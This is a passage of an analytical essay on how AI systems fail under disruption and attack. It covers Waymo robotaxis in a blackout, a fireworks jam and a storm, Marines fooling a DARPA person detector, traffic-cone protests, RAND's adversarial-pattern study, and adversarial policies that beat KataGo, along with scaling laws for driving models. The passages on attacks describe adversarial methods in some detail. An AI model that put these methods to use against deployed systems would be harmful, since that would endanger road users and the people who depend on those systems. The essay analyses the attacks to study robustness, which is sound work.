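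Smith calls this speculation, and wrote most of it before Waymo gave its explanation. Waymo mentioned a backlog of requests but didn't say in what order it handled them. It has since told the city that it created a triage system for operational problems. This partly supports Smith's suggestion, although the system may apply to phone calls rather than cars.

### Independent trouble and shared trouble

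Human helpers are a cheap fallback when cars get into trouble independently of one another. In the illustration, with one request an hour from each of 1,000 cars, the number of busy helpers averages 8.3 with a standard deviation of about 2.9. A staff of 20 would be enough more than 99.9% of the time. Larger fleets need fewer helpers per car because random variations partly cancel out. A fleet of 10,000 cars could have the same safety margin, about four standard deviations, with 120 helpers, or 12 per thousand cars instead of 20.

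None of this helps when one event affects every car at once. Ten times as many cars then need ten times as many helpers, all in the same hour. Keeping 83 people on duty all year instead of 20, at an invented cost of $20 an hour each, would add about $11 million a year. If there is one five-hour blackout a year, the 63 extra people do 315 hours of useful work, at about $35,000 an hour. Companies are unlikely to pay that voluntarily. They will staff for ordinary days, and much of the burden of the shortfall will fall on ambulance crews and other drivers. Smith says that emergency workers in cities such as San Francisco are in effect subsidising driverless cars.

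There are cheaper ways to prepare. Zoox, a rival owned by Amazon, told the senator that it monitors how busy its helpers are and, when necessary, puts fewer cars on the road, brings in more helpers or moves work to another centre. Missy Cummings wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Waymo couldn't hire backup helpers on the night of the blackout, because helpers need training and a separate certificate for each type of request. It would have to train them beforehand and keep them on call.

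### What Waymo changed

Waymo told the regulator on 30 January 2026, 41 days after the blackout, that it had made two changes. An internal alert now goes off when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. Staff can also mark a region as blacked out, and cars there ask for confirmation less often. This should work because a signal that appears dark may be a lit one that the car's cameras missed, but that is much less likely when the whole district has no power.

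The repair was quick compared with the six months of school bus violations, probably because the cars could already cross a dark intersection and Waymo mainly had to change when they asked for help. The cost of adapting, A, was therefore probably low. The blackout was very expensive, as it left about 130,000 residents without power, so it is a poor example of a disruption that costs little to produce. However, b looks small, because marking a blackout does not help with a flood or a fireworks crowd, and even the alert responds to only one type of request. An alert for any sudden rise in requests would cover more situations.

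Asking for confirmation less often also carries a risk, because each check Waymo removes was a chance to catch a mistake. Waymo introduced the confirmations in its early days out of caution. The company told the city that its cars had made the 7,000 crossings without incident. That record is reassuring, but the true accident rate could still be as high as about one in 2,300 crossings (the usual 95% limit), and helpers had checked some of the 7,000.

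At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised and said it had also improved its staffing for major incidents. KQED reports that the company's representatives wouldn't say how many people it had added. They also wouldn't commit to connecting the cars' software to the city's notices telling drivers to avoid an emergency. State law sets a clearer standard for the hotline, giving companies until 1 July 2026 to let emergency workers reach a human operator within 30 seconds.

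No later blackout of that size seems to have tested the new system, but within a year two other events affected many of Waymo's San Francisco cars at once.

### Fireworks and a storm

On 4 July 2026, the Golden Gate Bridge was closed for a fireworks display, and departing crowds filled the roads of the Presidio, a large park beside the bridge. Dozens of Waymo cars got stuck there, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Popa (2026) reports in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* that several ran out of charge and crews had to tow them. Clearing them took several hours, according to Trock (2026) in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*. Waymo said "extreme traffic congestion" had affected "several" of its vehicles.

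Driverless taxis encounter traffic jams regularly, but this one was hard because it lasted for hours and held many cars at once. Cars normally run low on charge at different times and drive to a depot one by one. In the jam they couldn't get there, and each car that ran out of charge made the jam worse for the cars behind it. Human helpers can't solve this by giving advice, because a car without power can't move.

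The helpers may have been out of reach anyway. Many people in the area lost mobile phone service, though it isn't publicly known whether the cars also lost their connections. Koopman told ABC7 that a car without communications can't get help, and added that even with a connection, a few dozen assistants couldn't free 100 cars at the same time. Waymo could have foreseen this disruption more easily than the blackout, because the city holds its fireworks on the same date every year. Charging the cars that afternoon, or keeping most of them out of the Presidio, would have required no learning.

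On 18 November 2026, heavy rain flooded streets in the Bay Area. Waymo tracked the storm, reduced its fleet beforehand and paused the service at around 11 am, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). One car still blocked a flooded intersection and another broke down elsewhere. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) describes several that caused traffic jams. That seems much better than December, though a forecast storm is easier to prepare for than a substation fire. The service was still closed at 3 pm, so Waymo lost at least four hours of fares across the whole Bay Area.

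### Whether to ask for proof about earthquakes

Koopman thinks regulators should now require some sort of proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. He calls the blackout "just a shot across the bow" in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. Waymo told the regulator that the blackout had raised no safety or reliability issues for the new state rules to address, because its cars had handled the vast majority of dark traffic signals correctly and it had already found ways to improve.

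Waymo's point about the signals is fair, but it doesn't answer Koopman. Within a minute, an earthquake could knock out the traffic lights, damage the roads, cut the phone network and send out every ambulance in the city. The cars would then need the most help when it was hardest to get. Marking a region as blacked out would help the cars handle the failed traffic lights, but only if the message reached them.

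Full proof is too much to ask, because nobody can stage an earthquake, and a simulated one includes only the damage its designers thought of. A narrower and more practical demand would be that the cars can get out of the way without human help, whatever has gone wrong. Smith has argued for years that the industry's definitions should include a stricter minimum of this kind. The label "level 4" is for cars that can reach a safe state without a human taking over, and in Smith's view, a car that simply pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver wouldn't, arguably doesn't deserve it.

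Getting out of the way is a fallback that covers many kinds of disruption, including blackouts, lost connections and overloaded helpers. It wouldn't always work, since a car in the middle of the Presidio jam had nowhere to go. A regulator could test it in ordinary conditions. Waymo could cut a few hundred cars off from their helpers on a quiet night, with staff standing by, and count how many were still in a traffic lane ten minutes later.

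## Opponents who look for weak points in machine vision and in Go programs

An opponent could time a disruption like the San Francisco substation fire for the hour when Waymo has the fewest helpers on duty. If L(π, d) is the harm done when a system π meets a disruption d, and p(d) is the chance that it meets d by accident, then the average harm from accidents is the sum of p(d) × L(π, d) over all disruptions. A maker can keep this average low by dealing with the common disruptions. But an opponent who knows the system picks whichever d makes L(π, d) largest, however small p(d) is.

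Suppose there are 1,000 equally common ways to walk up to a building, and a camera system recognises people in 999 of them. It recognises 99.9% of ordinary visitors, but an intruder who knows the remaining way gets past it every time.

The opponent also moves last, choosing an attack after the maker has settled on a design and put it into use. *PIPETTE* (2026), which deals with attacks on AI software agents, distinguishes "defense-adaptive" attackers, who know how the defence works, from "iterative-adaptive" ones, who refine the attack over repeated attempts. Either advantage lowers G, the cost of producing a new kind of disruption. If an attempt costs c and a share q of attempts succeed, finding a disruption costs c/q on average. At a hypothetical $200 an attempt, that is $10,000 if one attempt in 50 works, and $400 if good information raises the rate to one in two.

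### Cardboard, fir branches and traffic cones

In his book *Four Battlegrounds*, Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon policy analyst, describes a test in which q was close to 1. DARPA, the US military's research agency, had spent six days training a robot's person detector with a team of Marines, according to Business Insider. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach and touch the robot undetected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one walked behind the branches of a fir tree. According to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, the detector had learned to recognise people walking and little else.

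The Marines knew the system well after a week with it. Their materials cost almost nothing, so most of G was labour. At a made-up rate of $300 a day each, the eight Marines cost $2,400 for one day.

The test didn't measure the cost of adapting. DARPA could have retrained the detector on boxes and somersaults, and the Marines would presumably have tried something else. A plain motion sensor would have detected the Marines in all three tricks without any training, though deer and blowing branches would have set it off too. A test of eight people against one narrowly trained detector is weak evidence for Scharre's claim to Task & Purpose that "there will always be these edge cases". A detector trained on a wider range of human movement might well have caught the somersaults.

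A similar contest took place in San Francisco in July 2023. Safe Street Rebel, a group that opposes driverless cars, showed in a video that a traffic cone on the hood would stop one (Taylor, *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis*, 2023). A reporter for Mission Local (2023) followed four cyclists who reached their third car about 70 minutes after they met up. By September the group had stopped cars this way dozens of times, and each car stayed still until someone removed the cone (Urban@UW, *Armed with Traffic Cones, Protestors Are Immobilizing Driverless Cars*, 2023).

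KSL TV's *San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis* reports that Waymo called the protest "vandalism" and that Cruise pointed to the free rides it gave late-night workers. Both companies also said their cars were far safer than human drivers, according to NorCal Public Media's *Armed with traffic cones, protesters are immobilizing driverless cars*. That may well have been true on average, but the protesters were choosing the situations the cars faced.

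None of these replies included a promise to fix the software, and such a fix may not have been wise. A car with an unfamiliar object on its hood probably should stop, and a car trained to ignore cones there might also ignore something more important. The protesters had exploited a sensible fallback. The cheapest remedy was to send someone to remove the cone, which has to be done every time.

Waymo's word "vandalism" suggests that the threat of prosecution is another defence that needs no learning. It raises G, even if the cone costs $20. The threat seems to have worried the protesters, who would speak to reporters only anonymously because they weren't sure their protest was legal, according to LAist.

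### Computed patterns outdoors

Researchers have found much subtler ways to fool machine vision. An attacker can calculate how each pixel affects a network's output, then design a pattern that makes the network misread an image. One team 3D-printed a turtle that a network classified as a rifle. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), a study from the research organisation RAND, examined whether an enemy could use such attacks to hide from military AI.

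On a computer, the attacks cut a simple image classifier's accuracy from 73% to 8% when the attacker had an exact copy of it. They still cut it to 18% when the attacker knew neither the design nor the training data, so secrecy gave little protection.

Zhang and colleagues put printed patterns on a Jeep and drove it around outdoors while a drone filmed from above. They gave the attacker every advantage, including full knowledge of the three detection models. Digital versions of the patterns had cut detection almost to zero. The printed versions confused the models at low altitude but stopped working above about 100 feet, because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. The team estimates that at realistic distances an attacker would need a pattern at least the size of a football field.

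They also argue that a detector could still track a moving vehicle that was hidden from it in 99% of video frames, because at 30 frames a second it would find the vehicle every 3.3 seconds. This argument is weaker than the one about distance, because it assumes that errors in successive frames are independent. They probably aren't, since successive frames look almost the same.

Cruder methods often worked better than computed attacks. In a test on recorded voices, a speaker-identification program's accuracy fell from 82% to 70% after a computed attack, to 56% after the researchers added static, and to 32% after the most effective crude change. The comparison is a bit unfair because the computed attack's inventors had designed it to fool transcription software. But crude changes also require no knowledge of the target program.

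RAND's results on adaptation are more encouraging for the defender. In a simulation, small reflectors on vehicles lowered a radar detector's score from 57 to 32, and retraining brought it back to 56. Zhang and colleagues expect countermeasures to take days or weeks to develop and software updates to take hours to install. Noticing the attack could take much longer, since a vehicle the detector misses doesn't set off an alarm.

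Scharre's story and the RAND study are compatible. A cardboard box hides the cues a detector relies on from every side and at any distance, whereas a computed pattern has to keep working once it is printed and as distance, angle and light change. So the cheap physical disruptions are crude ones that hide the usual cues or make the system fall back to cautious behavior. They work best where nobody is watching, because they tend to be obvious to people.

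RAND mainly advises combining different sensors. Doing so can have a large breadth, b, because any disguise, even one nobody has thought of yet, then has to fool all of them. But the software has to combine them well. An Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 had cameras, radar and a laser scanner. In the last 5.6 seconds, its software changed its classification of her at least six times, and each time it discarded the record of her earlier movement.

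### How a weak player beat KataGo

The cost of a cardboard box is hard to compare with the cost of retraining a detector. In the board game Go, researchers can measure the attacker's and the defender's effort in the same unit, the GPU day (one day of computing on one graphics processor). Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and they capture a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest public Go program, learned by playing against itself. It picks moves using a neural network and a search through possible continuations, and it plays better when it searches more.

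In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo. Its network played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When the program searched ahead, it predicted KataGo's replies by running KataGo's network, without access to the weights. Training started against an early, weak version of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones with more search, because an untrained network would lose every game to the full KataGo.

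The first weakness took only 20 GPU days to find. The new program got KataGo, playing without search, to end the game while KataGo was behind on points. After Wang and colleagues blocked this with a hand-written rule, the new program lost all 1,000 of its test games. They then trained another opponent against the patched KataGo.

After 2,223 GPU days of training, this opponent had found a weakness that is much harder to fix. The opponent lets KataGo surround a group of the opponent's stones, then surrounds KataGo's ring of stones from outside and captures it. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning is typically above 99% for most of the game, and often drops only one move before the capture. The opponent won 97% of games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move, which is enough for KataGo to play much better than any human. Amateurs can easily beat the opponent, because it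 is bad at ordinary Go.

Wang and colleagues estimate that training the adversary took 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) give a figure of 10% in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* because they estimate that KataGo's training took about 21,700 GPU days instead of about 15,900.

People could copy the strategy with little effort, so any number of opponents could use it, just as a whole fleet of cars can share one fix. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones, an enormous head start. Others used the same idea to beat several more Go programs.

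### What the defences cost

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from ring positions, later raising the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original opponent soon stopped winning. Tseng and colleagues then trained new opponents against the improved networks and tried two defences of their own. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and retraining KataGo against it. In the other, they built a new Go program on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case KataGo's type caused the weakness.

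The table lists new opponents that beat each defence, including one from Wang and colleagues' study. The GPU days measure the training each opponent needed beyond that of the network it started from.

| Defence | Extra training for the new opponent | Opponent's win rate (positions searched per move by the defender) |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, 5 months | 1,155 GPU days | 47% (4,096) |
| Ring positions, 1 year | 1,098 GPU days | 65% (4,096) |
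| Ring positions, 1 year | 1,701 GPU days | 91% (512), using a different trick |
| Ring positions, 1.4 years | 293 GPU days | 75% (4,096) |
| Nine rounds | 211 GPU days | 91% (512), but fails against much more search |
| Nine rounds | 1,237 GPU days | 81% (512), 4% (4,096) |
| Vision transformer | 409 GPU days | 78% (65,536) |

All but one of these opponents used some version of the ring. The exception set up a position in which KataGo gave away two stones and then couldn't recapture, because doing so would have repeated an earlier position, which the rules forbid.

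The defences themselves took little compute. KataGo's training used about 18,400 GPU days between December 2022 and May 2024, and if 0.3% of that went on ring positions, the defence took about 55 GPU days. The nine rounds added about 6,600 GPU days, but finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as training against them, so the retraining took only a few hundred. The transformer took 563 GPU days, though it was weaker than KataGo for the same amount of search.

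Adapting to a known attack therefore costs less than disrupting, the reverse of what the Waymo cases suggest. The cost of retraining against a known attack, r, is about G/18 in the nine rounds. If the maker waits for an attack to appear, adapting costs only r, but the program loses games in the meantime. To fix a weakness before anyone exploits it, the maker also has to find it, so the cost of adapting is A = G + r, or about 1.06 times G. The costs of disrupting and adapting per weakness are then almost equal, even with a breadth of 1.

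The opponent needs only one weakness, while the maker has to fix all of them. With N weaknesses and a breadth of b, the maker spends about 1.06 × G × N/b. The KataGo developer who commented under *Beyond the Board*, a summary of Tseng and colleagues' work, thinks N is very large. Ring positions differ in the size of the ring, whether the group inside is alive, and how many empty points each group has left, among other things. Ten such features with two possible values each would give 1,024 kinds of position. If each kind needed its own fix, the maker would spend nearly 1,100 times as much as the opponent.

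The true ratio is probably lower, because the fixes generalized a little. Each retrained network in the nine rounds could usually beat all the earlier attackers if it searched at least 16 positions per move. Some later attackers needed a lot of training and still won only when the network's search was limited. According to the developer, the network still fails because rings are rare in self-play, so it gets too little practice with them, and because what it learns from other large fights doesn't carry over well enough.

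### More search and stronger play

More search partly makes up for KataGo's blind spot, but it takes a lot of computation. Against the original KataGo, the ring opponent's win rate fell from 97% at 4,096 positions per move to 82% at one million and 72% at ten million. KataGo thus needed about 2,400 times as much search to raise its own win rate from 3% to 28%. The results at one million and ten million positions come from only 50 games each, and at ten million a single move takes more than an hour on good home hardware.

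The benefit of search depends on how many moves deep the mistake lies. KataGo's developer explains that search finds the repetition-rule trick more easily because it involves only two or three moves. Mistakes involving rings of stones are harder to find. After 1.4 years of practice with these rings, KataGo still lost 56% of games to the latest opponent when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move.

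Stronger play hasn't solved the problem either. By May 2024, KataGo had been trained with nearly twice as much compute as when Wang and colleagues attacked it, but it still lost most games to the newest ring opponent. Defending a program can also make it weaker in ordinary games. After the nine rounds, the defended network lost 66% of its games against the undefended version it started from.

In 2026 KataGo got transformer networks that misread complicated fights less often, according to *Transformers are here*, an announcement by AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis. It is unclear from this whether they can handle rings. The transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained could not, but it had far less training than KataGo's.

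In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one (권, 2026, *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*). *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026) reports that Shin received a two-stone handicap, that KataGo had only 20 seconds a move, and that Shin won the second game by protecting his handicap lead with careful play. The best human player therefore needed two free stones to win at ordinary Go, while the researcher who used the ring could give KataGo nine and still win. The versions and time limits differed, but the contrast suggests that a program's average strength is a poor guide to its worst-case performance.

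### Whether every learner has this problem

The type of network doesn't seem to be the cause, since the transformer failed too. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only itself may never explore positions it wouldn't create. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or using methods that aim directly for a strategy no opponent can exploit, as some poker programs do. Neither they nor Wang and colleagues tested either approach on Go.

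Failures of this kind also occur outside Go. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a system's robustness collapsed when the attackers retrained and their number changed. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026), researchers tested six defences against 432 versions of a learned attacker. The most damaging attackers were mostly different for each defence. This partly helps makers, because changing the defence forces the opponent to search again, but it also makes success against earlier attackers poor evidence of safety.

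The resources needed to find weaknesses may be falling. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents a method that, without training an opponent, searches for situations in which a system fails. This lowers G for attackers, but it also helps makers, because finding attacks took by far the most resources in the nine rounds.

AI can also speed up the repair. *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) describes contests in which AI coding agents attacked and defended a simulated car and a simulated humanoid robot. Agents in the driving contest had 40 minutes per session, whereas Waymo took months. Some defences worked and others kept failing. By the fifth of eight generations, the attackers in the humanoid contest had begun to target the new defences themselves. Each contest was run only once, and the tasks were as simple as walking three metres on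 flat ground, so it is too early to say which side gains more from faster programming.

In theory, knowing a Go player's strategy in advance need not give an opponent an advantage. Go hides nothing from either player and, under the usual scoring, has no draws, so perfect play wins for one of the two colours. A perfect player of that colour could publish every reply in advance and still win, whereas a rock-paper-scissors player who announces a fixed move loses to any opponent who hears it. KataGo's weakness is therefore reducible in principle. In practice, Go has around 10^172 possible positions and nobody can compute perfect play, so every real program makes mistakes that an opponent can find. In the physical world, there is no such guarantee even in principle, because some disruptions, such as lifting a car's wheels off the ground, leave it in a state where no driving policy can help.

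Amateur players give a better reason to think the gap could shrink. Once they understand the ring, they can defend against all its variations almost every time, even though they have played far fewer games than KataGo. Evidently, it is possible to learn the general idea instead of learning each variation separately.

People are also vulnerable to opponents who move last. Nobody has been able to play millions of games against a frozen copy of a human player, but anyone who did would probably find weaknesses. A human who loses twice to the same trick starts playing differently, while the KataGo that Wang and colleagues attacked stayed the same throughout. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update during an attack, a form of test-time adaptation. With such defences, the opponent would no longer always move last.

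Opponents of physical systems usually face a harder task than the Go researchers did. They can't play millions of practice games against a robotaxi on a public street, and each failed attempt takes time and may alert the company or the police. These obstacles mostly disappear if opponents can buy the machine or download its software and practise in private. They also do little to prevent a trick as simple as using a cone, which takes little practice.

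## How slowly rare cases are learned from driving data

KataGo still mishandles rings partly because they seldom come up in its practice games. Cars that learn from recordings of ordinary driving have the same problem. Their makers can't add a rare event to the recordings as easily as KataGo's developers added ring positions, so they have to wait for it to happen. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) argue in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* that the wait is much longer than one would expect, because a case ten times rarer takes about a hundred times as much training to learn.

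Both men lead Mobileye, which sells driver-assistance and self-driving systems, and their post ends by recommending Meteor, the company's own method for avoiding the problem. Mobileye gains if customers doubt rivals who rely on collecting ever more driving data. But the argument is mathematical, so anyone can check it.

### Signal, noise and the tail

The argument concerns a small neural network trained by stochastic gradient descent, the standard method. At each step, the method runs the network on one example and adjusts its weights slightly to reduce the difference between its output and the recorded answer. After T steps, each weight has changed by the sum of T small adjustments.

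A rare case that makes up a share p of all examples comes up about pT times in T training steps. Because its right answer is always the same, the resulting adjustments all go in the same direction and add up to a signal of about pT.

Nearly all the other steps involve common scenes, and many of these have more than one right answer. A driver behind a parked van may pass it or wait, but a recording shows only one choice. If half of drivers pass and half wait, a network that has learned this predicts 50% for each, yet every recording still pushes its weights a little towards what that driver did. These pushes average zero but don't cancel exactly, so over T steps the weights drift by about √T times the size of one push, like someone who steps left or right at the toss of a coin. If d numbers describe each input, only about 1/√d of a typical push falls in the direction that matters for the rare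 case, so the noise in that direction is about √(T/d).

The signal-to-noise ratio is p√(Td). The network learns the case reliably only once this ratio reaches about 1, so T must be at least about 1/(d·p²).

For example, if p is one in a million and d is 1,000, the bound is a billion steps. By then the case has come up 1,000 times and the noise has also grown to 1,000. If the case were ten times rarer, the bound would be 100 billion steps.

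Getting from one case to the overall error rate requires an assumption about how common the various cases are. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua rank them by frequency and assume that the i-th has a probability proportional to i^(−β), where β is a number above 1. A smaller β means a heavier tail. The rest is algebra:

1. If the network has learned every case more common than the i-th, the share of scenes it hasn't learned, ε, is the sum of the remaining probabilities, which is proportional to i^(1−β).
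2. Solving for i gives i ∝ ε^(−1/(β−1)), so the rarest case that the network has to learn has a probability p ∝ ε^(β/(β−1)).
3. Putting this p into the bound gives T ∝ 1/(d·ε^(2β/(β−1))), or, turned round, ε ∝ T^(−(β−1)/(2β)).

If β = 2, the error falls as T^(−1/4), so cutting it to a tenth takes 10,000 times as much training. If β = 1.25, the error falls as T^(−0.1), and the same improvement takes ten billion times as much. The training required therefore depends heavily on β, which the post doesn't estimate for driving.

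### What waiting alone would cost

A learner unaffected by noise would still have to see a case before learning it, which takes about 1/p examples. Repeating the algebra with 1/p in place of 1/(d·p²) gives an error that falls as T^(−(β−1)/β). For β = 1.25 that is T^(−0.2), so cutting the error to a tenth takes 100,000 times as much data, compared with ten billion times as much for the learner affected by noise.

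The noise bound is the larger of the two only when p is below 1/d. With d = 1,000, a case that makes up one example in 100 takes about 100 steps to appear and only about 10 to overcome the noise, so the noise doesn't matter. The events that worry car companies are much rarer than one in 1,000, so noise would matter a great deal in learning them if real networks behaved like this one.

The cost of waiting is structural as long as the maker only records what happens to come along. No learning method can find out the answer to an unrelated case it has never met. The noise, on the other hand, belongs to the training method. A plain lookup table that stored every scene with its answer would learn each of these rare cases after one sighting, because their answers never vary. (It would be useless on a real road, where no scene repeats exactly.)

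Engineers can also reduce the noise problem by repeating examples. Suppose a one-in-a-million case appears ten times in ten million recorded scenes. If engineers find those ten scenes and repeat them until they make up one training step in 1,000, the bound drops from a billion steps to 1,000. The network might memorise the ten recordings, so in practice it would need more varied examples, though not a billion steps' worth.

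The argument also has a gap. The appendix describes a network that solves the whole task, in which a separate unit handles each group of rare cases and outputs zero for common scenes. Training doesn't adjust such a unit on examples where it outputs zero, so once training has come close to this solution, common scenes should stop disturbing the weights that handle the rare ones. Proving the bound would require showing that training can't get close sooner than the bound implies, but the post only estimates how fast the noise grows. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua conjecture that deeper networks do even worse.

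I think the most important assumption is about breadth. In the post, each rare case has an answer chosen at random, so learning one case doesn't help with any other, which amounts to assuming that b = 1. Suppose instead that 100 equally rare cases have enough in common for the network to learn them as one. The combined case is 100 times as frequent, so the wait is 100 times shorter and the noise bound falls by a factor of 10,000. Only experiments can show whether rare events on real roads share this much.

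### The exponent from language models

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua cite the "Chinchilla law" for language models as evidence that slow learning is real. They say that under this law, error falls as T^(−α), where T is the amount of data and α is below 0.1. At α = 0.1, reducing the error a hundredfold takes 100^10, or 10^20, times as much data.

The law comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which introduced a language model called Chinchilla and drew on more than 400 training runs. The law predicts a model's loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next piece of text, as L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is the number of weights in the model and D is the amount of training text. E is the irreducible loss, which remains however large N and D become, because nobody can predict exactly what a writer will put next. This β is unrelated to the β of the tail.

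The published fit has exponents of about 0.34 for N and 0.28 for D, both well above 0.1, and an irreducible loss of 1.69. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues later found, in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), that the original fitting program had stopped too early. Their corrected exponents are higher, at 0.348 and 0.366, with an irreducible loss of 1.82. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fits a different collection of text and gets 0.353 for both exponents.

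Small differences in an exponent have enormous effects on the data required:

| Source of the exponent | Exponent for data | Data needed for a hundredfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Noise bound with β = 1.25 | 0.1 | 10^20 times as much |
| Waiting to see each case once, β = 1.25 | 0.2 | 10 billion times as much |
| Original Chinchilla fit | 0.285 | about 10 million times as much |
| Separate fit to other text | 0.353 | about 470,000 times as much |
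| Corrected fit by Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.366 | about 290,000 times as much |

In the last three rows, the hundredfold gain is in the part of the loss that more data can reduce. The two Mobileye researchers may have meant the whole loss. With the original fit and a model of unlimited size, going from a billion to a trillion units of text lowers the whole loss from 2.81 to 1.85, which looks like an exponent of about 0.06. But the whole loss can't go below 1.69, so no amount of data could reduce it a hundredfold. The figure of 10^20 therefore doesn't follow from the Chinchilla law on either reading.

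All the multipliers in the table are unreliable, because they extend a curve far beyond the data it was fitted to. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) describes a test in which researchers fitted the Chinchilla formula to small training runs and used it to predict larger runs, with up to 50 times as much compute as any run used for the fit. The predictions were poor and got worse as the gap in compute grew.

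Loss depends on how much probability a model gave to what actually happened, so it isn't a failure rate. In the example of the parked van, a model that correctly gives 50% to passing and 50% to waiting has a loss of 0.69 every time, although either choice would be safe. A model can also have a low average loss and still be dangerous in rare scenes. Suppose that in one scene in a million, the model gives the only safe action a probability of 0.005%. The loss in that scene is about 10, but it adds only 0.00001 to the average, which is too little for a company watching the average to notice.

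### Measurements from driving

Driving companies have also published scaling laws. The largest of these studies, Waymo's *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), used 447,000 hours of human driving, or about 5.6 million miles. Waymo trained 84 models of different sizes to use five seconds of observation to predict how up to eight road users would move over the next 11 seconds.

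The loss fell towards a constant as a power of the training compute. The best model size grows as C^0.63 and the best number of training examples as C^0.44, where C is compute, so ten times the compute calls for a model about 4.3 times as large and about 2.8 times as many examples. The best driving models were about 50 times smaller than the best language models for the same compute, which suggests that driving needs more data per parameter. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that this is partly because so much of the data shows cars driving straight.

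A model can predict a human driver's path accurately and still drive badly. In an open-loop test, the model proposes a path at each moment of a recording, and researchers measure how far it is from the path the human driver took. In a closed-loop test, the model drives in a simulator, and its mistakes affect what it sees next. If the car drifts 20 centimetres to the left, it has to continue from a position that may never appear in its training data.

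Waymo's models also improved in closed-loop tests, where the number of failed scenarios fell roughly as a power of compute, again towards a constant. If that constant is real, some failures will remain however much compute Waymo uses on this kind of model. But the team counted a scenario as failed if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had, so some of the remaining failures may be safe driving at a different pace. The constant could also come from repetition in the data or from the simplified scene descriptions the models received. Baniodeh and colleagues warn that their experiments cover too small a range of compute to establish a power law for driving performance.

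Two other studies found that closed-loop gains faded. In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), Naumann, Gu and colleagues, mostly at the chipmaker NVIDIA, trained a model to plan the next three seconds of driving from camera images. They used between 16 and 8,192 hours of recordings. As a fraction of the error at 16 hours, the open-loop error with x hours of recordings was about 0.54 + 1.36·x^(−0.40).

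The exponent of 0.40 is quite high, but the floor of 0.54 means that further progress requires much more data. Starting from 8,192 hours, the team estimates that a 1% improvement would take about 4,000 more hours, a 3% improvement about 29,000 and a 5% improvement about 273,000. According to the formula, even unlimited data would reduce the error by only about 7%. These estimates are probably too optimistic, because when the team fitted the curve to the smaller datasets, it predicted that 4,793 hours would be enough for a level of accuracy that actually took 8,192.

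But that floor applies to one small model. A model with about 1.7 times as many weights matched the smaller one's best result with roughly 3,000 hours of data instead of 8,192. So at least part of the apparent limit on learning from data could be reduced here by using a larger network.

In NVIDIA's simulator, the cars drove farther before leaving the road as the training data grew to 256 hours. With more data than that, the distance stayed at about one kilometre, although the open-loop error kept falling. Larger models didn't help. Naumann and colleagues attribute the plateau partly to the drifting problem, since recordings of good drivers contain few examples of recovering from a mistake.

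The third study, *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2024), came from the Chinese carmaker Li Auto and academic partners and used 30,000 hours of driving. It found that open-loop error fell in proportion to the amount of data raised to the power −0.188. The closed-loop tests showed no such law. Their safety scores rose quickly at first and then more slowly from about 200,000 clips.

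Waymo's better closed-loop result might be due to the task. Its models received a list of road users, lanes and traffic lights, while the models in the other two studies had to interpret simulator images that may not have been fully realistic. NVIDIA's simulator test also covered only two stretches of highway with little traffic. I would put more weight on the Waymo study for planning and less for driving as a whole, because a car that plans well can still fail to detect a school bus's stop arm.

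None of the three studies measures how quickly a car learns to handle events as rare as a flooded road or a police roadblock. In NVIDIA's data, 92% of the driving was lane keeping, so the average error mostly reflects that task. The exponent for lane changes, which made up 3% of the data, was lower (0.35 against 0.41). This fits the idea that less common parts of driving improve more slowly, but lane changes are hardly rare, and they may improve more slowly because they are harder.

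### Adding the right clips

Zheng and colleagues also sorted their clips into 23 types of scenario and picked two on which the model did badly. They then increased the number of clips of those two types while keeping the total at two million.

One type was joining a highway from a side road. The average error fell by about 25%, from 0.786 to 0.593, when the number of clips quadrupled from 643 to 2,569. The other type was a lane change near a side road, where the error fell by 33% when the number of clips rose from 4,972 to 21,836.

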